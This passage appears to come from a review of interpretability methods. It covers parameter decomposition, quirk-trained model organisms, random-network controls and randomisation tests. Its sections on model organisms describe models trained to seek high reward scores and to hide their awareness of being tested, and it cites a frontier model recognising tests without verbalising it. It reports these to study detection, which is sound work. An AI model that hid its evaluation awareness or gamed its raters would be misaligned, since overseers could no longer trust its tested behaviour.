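Each subcomponent responds to a single input direction, v_c, and writes to a single output direction, u_c. For example, take a matrix that multiplies the first of two inputs by 3 and the second by 2. One way to divide it uses one subcomponent for each input. If the second input is zero, the second subcomponent has no effect and can be removed. Another way uses the input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the input (1, 0), these subcomponents produce (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), which add up to the correct output, (3, 0). Neither can be removed without changing this output, so the first division is better.

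To find the better division automatically, the method also trains a function that gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. It multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. An unimportant subcomponent must therefore not affect the output, whether it is present, absent or somewhere in between. A penalty keeps the importances low.

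This worked on every toy network that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried, including the superposition toy and two on which the earlier version struggled. They could check the results because they knew the correct parts in advance.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a revised method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main change is that the method uses numbers chosen to damage the output as much as possible, as well as random ones. This should rule out false explanations. Without this test, one could invent a separate part to give the right output for each training example, creating a lookup table that describes nothing in the network.

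The method divided the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 working subcomponents. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in the text. The model's prediction error was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It rose to 2.94 with only the ones that mattered, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The damage test gave mixed results. A search for the most harmful combination of unimportant subcomponents found one that changed the output by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, on a scale where 0 means identical to the original. Some combinations are therefore harmful, although the method is meant to make all of them harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but that leaves no clear standard for how much robustness is enough.

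SAEs and related methods tend to split a general latent into many narrow ones when researchers allow more latents. Bushnaq and colleagues' method didn't show this pattern in toy networks with known answers or in a language model. When they allowed eight times as many subcomponents in the language model, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The method also found a pair of subcomponents, spread over several attention heads, that together make the model attend to recent words. Removing one of them greatly reduced this attention.

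The evidence for most explanations is less direct when the answer isn't known. For a prompt where the model should close an angle bracket, the researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents. Removing two of these from the full model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, so those two matter. But the circuit failed completely when the researchers added back other subcomponents in the most harmful combination, and the circuit that withstood this test was much larger.

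Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. After they changed one subcomponent's output direction, the model tended to complete emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed unrelated text less than the edit did, but fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed it more. They acknowledge that they chose this case because it looked easy. The edit still shows that a subcomponent can have the predicted effect in a language model, which no toy network could have shown.

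### Sixty-one models with a known quirk

A model organism is a full-sized model that researchers train to have a certain behaviour, or quirk. Auditors then try to find the quirk with their tools. In one such test, reported in 2025, teams used SAEs and other methods to discover that a model had learned to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers. The researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not how the model produces it. They usually add the quirk by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas an unwanted behaviour in an ordinary model comes from much more varied training.

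In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the method of adding a quirk to a model matters. They made 61 models of about a billion parameters each from OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Each model had one of three quirks: it treated false claims about baking as true (such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F), favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in military discussions.

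They added each quirk in seven ways. Six trained a finished model further on conversations that show the quirk, documents that describe it, or pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk. They used each of these three kinds of data both alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method put the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to finish the model, and repeated that stage of training. The researchers consider this integrated method more realistic.

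A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The OLMo models in the main results showed the baking quirk on 23–31% of relevant prompts, the Italian food quirk on 9–15% and the submarine quirk on 75–81%. The original model's rates were 3%, 3% and 21%. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared at most 1% of the time. The researchers also left out the submarine models trained on documents, because a language model could sometimes guess the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary outputs.

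The matching isn't perfect. For Italian food, the range of 9% to 15% means some models gained almost twice as much of the quirk as others. But the integrated OLMo model, at 11.5%, was near the middle of that range, so a weak quirk doesn't explain why the tools did badly on it.

Szablewski and colleagues used four tools, mostly on the difference between the activations of the model with the quirk and those of the model it came from:

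- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average difference to the activations as the model writes, which should exaggerate the quirk. A language model then reads the text and guesses what the quirk is.
- The logit lens converts activations directly into scores for words.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for what the later layers usually do.

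Results varied widely between models with the same quirk. The integrated training method gave oracles and steering their lowest or second-lowest scores for every quirk and both starting models. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food quirk. Otherwise, which training methods were easy or hard depended on the quirk, the tool and the starting model.

The integrated method's scores may be low partly because the comparison is harder. The difference between the model and its state before preference training includes everything the model learned at that stage, and the quirk is only a small part of that. This would also make the integrated method a better test, since an auditor of an ordinary model has no version that lacks only the unwanted behaviour.

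In eight comparisons between OLMo models, adding unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that even a small amount reliably made quirks harder to find. The source of the quirk data had a more consistent effect. Submarine models trained on entirely synthetic examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on examples adapted from existing data.

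Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation doesn't seem to be due to chance. However, the researchers repeated the training only for the baking quirk, which the tools rarely found anyway.

The largest effect came when the researchers used each model as a teacher and trained an ordinary model from the other family to imitate its answers. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did, but the oracles were right about them only 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the models that had learned the quirk directly. The oracles were right only 5.6% of the time for students whose teachers had learned the quirk from pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary writing, which lacks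 that style.

If they are right, some earlier successes came from detecting the training data rather than the behaviour. But a model that is harder to interpret isn't necessarily more realistic. To find out which method best imitates accidental quirks, researchers would need examples of such quirks that they had already discovered another way. The models are also small and the quirks harmless, so the percentages may be quite different for deception in a large model.

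### A model that hides its awareness of being tested

The other model organism has a behaviour more relevant to safety. Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Developers look for this by reading the model's reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, though, Opus 4.6 identified the tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

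Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They trained it first on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, then on reasoning from which another model had removed any discussion of tests or the symbol.

The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Across all the prompts, it tended to appear where the original model would have remarked that a question looked like a test question, but not where that model would have suspected that someone was testing its safety. The rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3% when the researchers told the model that it was being tested, and the rate on every dataset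 they tried fell below 1% when they told it that it wasn't. On a test of how models behave as agents, however, the rate stayed below 1% even when they told the model it was being tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The table shows the chance that a tool, applied just before the model starts to reason, gives a higher score to an answer with the symbol than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5.

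| Tool | WildChat (user chats) | BBH (reasoning problems) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Probe from contrasting prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

These scores probably overstate how well the tools work. Except for the probe from contrasting prompts, each row shows the best of 10 to 22 versions. On BBH, the opening word alone, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with a score of 0.97, so a tool can do well there without detecting awareness. The oracle's advantage shrinks when the researchers also choose the best version of the original model, which reached a median of 0.58 without the oracle's training.

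The probe built from contrasting prompts had learned the difference between being told "this is a test" and "this is a real user". It was useless as a detector on three of the four datasets but was the best direction for steering. Pushing the activations towards "test" raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore be used to change a behaviour even if it can't be used to predict when the behaviour will occur without steering.

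### How much does failing an easy test show?

Gupta and colleagues defend easy tests by arguing that a tool that can't find the circuit in a tiny single-task network won't give faithful results on a large language model. Donnelly and colleagues similarly take the tools' failure on their model as a bad sign for harder cases, because the model relies on obvious cues and even outputs a symbol indicating its belief.

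Failure where the answer is known suggests failure on trained networks only if the test is easier in every way that affects the tool. Korznikov and colleagues' test of SAEs met this condition. Its artificial activations had the structure that SAEs assume, so an unusual network can't explain the features that most of the SAEs missed. A false proof on SoundnessBench is even clearer evidence against a verifier, which is supposed to be correct for every network.

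EAP's poor result on InterpBench is less convincing because those networks have small gradients, which make them harder for EAP than an ordinary model might be. AlgZoo's tiny recurrent network is also less convincing as evidence, because its design makes it hard to analyse even without training.

Donnelly and colleagues' test is easy in that the cues are obvious, but hard in that the tools had to work on a model that had been fine-tuned since the researchers built them. The fine-tuning may have moved the information to other directions. A probe trained on the symbol itself would help to show whether the activations contain the information. If it succeeded, the problem would be transferring the tools between models, which an auditor could avoid by building them on the model under test.

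The tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* could compare each model with an earlier version. They generally did worse without that comparison, so their failures with it are a warning for anyone auditing a model without an earlier version. The failures are weaker evidence about much larger models, because an activation oracle is itself a language model, and one with a billion parameters may be bad at explaining activations.

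A tool's success is more convincing if its developers couldn't have tuned it to the way the test network was made. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that learned the same quirk in several different ways, including student models that learned it from a teacher model. If an oracle found the Italian-food quirk in all of these models, it would be much less likely to be detecting the style of one set of training data.

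## What counts as an adequate control?

A control should remove only what the claim is about. To show that a language model's later layers learned grammar, a researcher would ideally compare the model with one that has the same architecture, word embeddings and typical activations, but whose later layers learned no grammar. Nobody can build that model exactly, so real controls remove too much or too little, which limits the claims they can test.

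A random network differs from a trained one in so many ways that opposite effects can cancel out. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear function can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image classifiers, using R², where 1 is perfect. They compared each trained layer with a copy that had random weights and received the same inputs. In ResNet-50, the trained layers scored on average only 0.003 lower than the random ones, so training appeared to make no difference.

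But training had made a difference, which the researchers found by copying one property at a time from the trained weights to the random ones. The trained singular vectors (the directions that each matrix stretches) raised the score by 0.035, while the trained singular values lowered it by 0.021 and the trained level of activation sparsity by 0.022. Averaging over layers can also hide effects. In another classifier, SqueezeNet, the average difference was −0.006, but it was +0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and −0.130 in layers that detect spatial patterns.

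### Ten controls

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network at step 0 | Architecture, starting weights | All training | Training produced the result | Its weights and activations may differ in size from the trained network's |
| Re-randomised weights, matched mean and variance | Architecture, overall size of each weight matrix | Spectra and everything learned | The result needs more than weights of the right size | Random layers still pass on structure in the input |
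| The same, with embeddings kept | Also the trained embeddings and output weights | What the layers between them learned | Those layers add to the embeddings | Trained layers can win just by preserving the embeddings better |
| Shuffled weights | Every value in each matrix | The arrangement of the values | The arrangement matters | Shuffling also changes the spectrum and the total weight into each neuron |
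| Original singular values, random singular vectors | How strongly each matrix stretches its inputs | Which directions it stretches | The learned directions matter | Sparsity may change too, so the cause stays unclear |
| Random rotation of activations | All the information, distances and angles | The role of single neurons | Single neurons represent concepts | A linear probe scores the same, whether or not the network learned anything |
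| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, training method | The link between inputs and labels | The result depends on learning the real task | The network still learns to tell the inputs apart |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture, data, training run | Later learning | The result arose after the checkpoint | It hides whatever the network learned early |
| Noise inputs | Trained weights | Structure in the input | The score depends on that structure | Random networks can pass this test too |
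| Partly random tool | Trained network, data | Part of what the tool learned | A good score requires that part | The rest of the tool can compensate, and the network's training isn't tested |

Using a network's initial weights as the control, rather than re-randomised ones, can affect the result. Heap and colleagues found that, for the larger Pythia models, SAEs gave results closer to the trained model's on the re-randomised networks than on the network at step 0. They suggest this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights. Larger weights can make the residual stream grow faster from block to block. A tool that distinguishes a trained network from its own starting point may therefore be responding only to the difference in weight size.

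Random weights with the same variance as the trained ones can still have a different spectrum, though. In the earlier example of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with one learned direction of strength 3, the largest singular value was 3.33, while random weights with the same variance would have a largest singular value of about 2.01. The learned direction accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so spreading that variance over the whole matrix removes the outlier and barely raises the other singular values.

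Randomising a single layer can show where an effect comes from. Spiridonov and colleagues compared two VGG-16 networks, one trained to sort images into 10 classes and the other into 100. Reconstruction scores were on average 0.124 lower in the 100-class network. When they gave random layers the same inputs as the trained ones, the gap was 0.123. The gap therefore came almost entirely from the layers' inputs rather than their own trained weights.

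### What a rotation tests

Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cats. Rotating their activations by 45° gives two new units, one that adds the signals and one that subtracts them. Neither unit represents a single animal, but the next layer could reverse the rotation and work exactly as before.

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to 256 units in an AlexNet image classifier they had trained to recognise places. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept, such as a lamp, if the image areas where it was most active overlapped enough with the areas people had labelled as that concept. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence against the idea that almost any direction in the activations would look meaningful.

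The effect of rotation depends on the architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a rotation test on networks in which no activation function acted on the units. Rotation didn't reduce the number of interpretable units in a modified ResNet-50, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Without one, there is no such alignment for rotation to disrupt, so the number of interpretable units may not drop even if the network has learned concepts.

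### Shuffled labels and random directions

Shuffling the data given to the tool is often easier than altering the network. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this to judge how similarly two networks represent the same examples. It keeps one network's activations in order, shuffles the other's, and recalculates the similarity. The test assumes that if the networks were unrelated, every pairing of the examples would be equally likely.

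A test can be too easy to pass if other patterns in the data could produce the same result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested whether a model's representations of genes reflect which genes regulate which. Two genes might have similar representations only because they are active in the same cells, so one control shuffled the labels only among pairs of genes with similar levels of joint activity and similar numbers of neighbours. To pass the strictest test, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every control.

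Researchers testing a claim about a direction in the activations have two controls to choose from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain themselves, uses both. The first is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations, which shows whether a typical direction would have the same effect on the output. The second is a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which shows whether the fitting procedure can produce the effect without any real information. The shuffled-label control was the stricter test in that study.

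*World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses similar controls when removing information. The researchers removed everything from a transformer's activations that a linear map could predict from simple word embeddings, then probed what was left. A probe might do worse after any large removal, so in one control they removed a random part of the activations that held the same share of the variance. In another, they repeated the removal with the embeddings assigned to the wrong items.

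It helps to set a pass mark before running a control. Spiridonov and colleagues required their more flexible decoders to score below 0.1 on shuffled targets in at least 90% of cases, but they did so in only 58%. They used a linear decoder for their main results. The comparison between trained and random layers was more robust than the raw scores, since the most flexible decoder and the linear one gave the same ranking in 18 of 20 cases.

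### The randomisation test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and a way to randomise the network. They then make B randomised networks, apply the same method to each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

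If the trained network were just one more randomised network, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the B other randomised networks. The smallest possible p-value is its chance of coming first, 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any B, but a small B makes a real difference harder to detect.

The researcher has to repeat the whole method on each randomised network, including any choices made during the analysis. Suppose they probe 12 layers of the trained network and report only the best one. If the layers were independent, a trained network no different from 20 randomised ones would have a 44% chance of beating all 20 in at least one layer. A fair test would compare the trained network's best layer with each randomised network's best layer.

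In an invented example, a probe is 85% accurate on a trained network, while probes on randomised networks average 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe on the trained network is 35 points better than guessing, but 30 of those points are available without training. Training adds the other 5 points, which removes a quarter of the errors.

With 100 randomised networks, none would be likely to reach 85%, so p would be 0.0099. Two variations, also invented, show why the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect:

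| Invented case | Trained network | Randomised networks | p, with 100 randomised networks | Gain over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 85% | 80%, standard deviation 1 point | 0.0099 | 5 points |
| Smaller gain, less variation | 80.5% | 80%, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.0099 | 0.5 points |
| Same gain, more variation | 85% | 80%, standard deviation 5 points | about 0.17 | 5 points |

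A gain of half a point can be as statistically significant as a gain of 5 points, and a gain of 5 points can be insignificant, so researchers should report the size of the gain as well as the p-value. The earlier experiment on the locations of cities resembles the insignificant 5-point gain.

The p-value also leaves out uncertainty about the trained network's score. If the 85% came from 1,000 test sentences, its standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. Retraining the network from another seed could change the score further. Researchers can estimate the sampling error with little compute by resampling the sentences and reusing the stored activations, but estimating the variation between seeds requires more trained networks.

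### When several explanations fit

Beating randomised networks doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about a network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if a certain neuron were switched off. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the candidates has the lowest error.

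The paper gives a small example where this fails. An input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly when B is set to 0, and a circuit containing only B does the same when A is set to 0. The circuit with both neurons also reproduces it perfectly.

A randomised control can't distinguish between these circuits. If no randomised network reproduced the input, all three circuits would beat every randomised network and have the same p-value. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the one with both neurons, which is the most complete description, and would still leave A and B tied.

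Extra interventions can rule out the wrong explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1, the real output is always 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts that the output still equals X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Testing fewer interventions can never narrow the candidates, because every explanation that fitted before would still fit. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain.

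Non-identifiability is one of four failure modes that the paper distinguishes:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This could happen with a linear probe for a property that the network stores in a circle.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
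- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

Randomised networks are most useful for checking whether a score reflects learned computation, because they show how high the score can be without any. Researchers can detect estimation error by repeating the analysis with other seeds and data, and misspecification by reporting how badly the best explanation fits.

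### Positive controls

A positive control contains what the tool is meant to find, and it is needed most when the tool finds nothing. For instance, probes for sentiment did no better on trained BERT than on random copies in the earlier experiment, but that experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Repeating it with the same number of sentences, on a property that BERT certainly computes and that single words don't reveal, would help show whether it was. If the probes again did no better on trained BERT, we could conclude little from the sentiment result.

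The compiled networks, planted counterexamples and artificial activations described earlier are all positive controls. Researchers learn more from them by varying the strength of what they plant, because the weakest version the tool finds shows how much a negative result can rule out.

A positive control can also show how high a score could go. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues trained a replacement of the same size to make its input as easy to reconstruct as possible. The replacement scored higher than both the trained and the random layer in almost every case. So when a trained layer scored low, a layer of the same size could usually have scored higher.

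### Comparing across training

A single random network shows only where training started. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should follow a model throughout training, citing the example of neurons that respond to only one class of image. Later work found that these neurons, which once looked like a promising way to interpret networks, harm performance and are left over from early in training. A comparison with a random network would probably have shown, correctly, that training produced these neurons, but it wouldn't have shown that they harm performance.

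Induction heads are a more successful case. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They form suddenly, early in training, just as language models get better at learning from examples in their prompts. This timing makes a link between the heads and that improvement more plausible than a single comparison of a trained and an untrained model could.

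Two things can appear together without one causing the other, since much else changes at the same time. Biderman and colleagues therefore point to an experiment on grammar by Chen and colleagues, who altered the point at which a model developed its internal representation of sentence structure and found that the later jump in grammatical ability depended on that representation. This is much stronger evidence of causation than observing that the two increase together.

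An early checkpoint used as a control must come from before the network learns what is being studied. Language models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs and triples of words are common, so a control from after this stage would hide that learning. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, out of 300,000 in the standard run. Using a checkpoint from step 100,000 as the control would make the later network look as if it had learned few of them. Comparing several checkpoints avoids guessing which one to use, but outside researchers can do this only if the developer has saved and released them.

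### Are random networks too different?

One objection is that a random network is too unlike a trained one to be a fair comparison. Spiridonov and colleagues similarly write that the gap between the two is weak evidence of what training changed.

This is a serious problem when a tool gives different results on the two networks, but it matters less when the results are the same. If explanations of SAE latents score equally well on a trained transformer and a random one, a high score evidently doesn't require learned features, however unusual the random transformer is. Training could still affect the score in ways that cancel out, as in ResNet-50, but we couldn't detect those effects from a high score alone.

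A control that more closely resembles the trained network may keep part of what the network learned. For example, a control that keeps Pythia's trained word embeddings is right for testing a claim about the transformer blocks, but it would hide most of the evidence that the model as a whole learned geography. Requiring a result to beat every available control can therefore be too strict.

Changing one property at a time, as Spiridonov and colleagues did, addresses the objection better than looking for a single perfect control. They found that the trained singular values and the trained sparsity each lowered reconstruction in all 13 networks. But no single property explained the difference between trained and random layers in every network, and their controls don't show how the properties interact.

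### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers judge a tool only by whether it helps with a practical task. That test still needs a control, but as with the safety probes discussed earlier, the control can be a simpler method, such as a text classifier. A random network becomes necessary when someone claims that a probe detects the model's own understanding of harm, perhaps to argue that the probe will also work on requests unlike any in the test.

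*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't call for such tests in exploratory work, where researchers look for ideas to test later, or in studies of whether people find an explanation helpful.

A more practical objection is the computing time that controls require. According to the paper, rotating activations or re-randomising one block takes at most a single run of the network, with no retraining. That is true for probes, but SAE controls require training a new SAE on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of their SAEs. At that rate, training one on each of 20 random networks would take ten days, for a single layer and a single setting. With only one random network, p can't be lower than 0.5, but the size of the gap between the trained and random networks' scores can still be informative if scores vary little between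 random networks. Testing two or three random networks would begin to show whether they do.

### Controls for each kind of tool

Verifiers and estimators are not meant to show what a network has learned, so a random network is a test case for them rather than a control. Testing a verifier requires networks with planted counterexamples and, ideally, a separate program to check its proofs. An estimator should be compared with a reference value from a very long sampling run on the same trained network, and it should be more accurate than sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

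For a saliency map, researchers should randomise all the weights and, separately, compute the map for a different label on the trained network. Each change should alter the map when the image contains several objects and only one of them matters to the answer. Such images also serve as a positive control, because the correct map is at least roughly known.

When a probing study makes a claim about the whole model, a fully random network is a suitable control. If the claim is about the later layers, the study should test the probe on a network with trained embeddings and random layers above them, and also on the embeddings alone. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. To claim that the network uses the property, the study also needs to intervene on the network.

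SAEs need two controls because both the network and the SAE have been trained. A re-randomised network with matched variance tests what the network's training added, and a partly random SAE tests what the SAE's training added. The partly random SAE also accounts for chance matches, which Korznikov and colleagues note will occur when tens of thousands of latents are searched for a given concept. Scores should measure something specific, such as a latent's effect on the next word or facts that the researchers listed in advance.

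A circuit should do better than random circuits of the same size and made of the same kinds of components. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights shows whether the search can create the behaviour by itself. Researchers should also check whether the circuit reproduces the full network's answers, including its mistakes, and look for other circuits that do equally well.

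When auditors look for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model, the original model is a weak control because it lacks both the behaviour and the style of the extra training data. A better control is a copy of the original trained on data of the same kind and style that doesn't teach the behaviour. If a tool reports the behaviour in that copy too, it is probably detecting the style.
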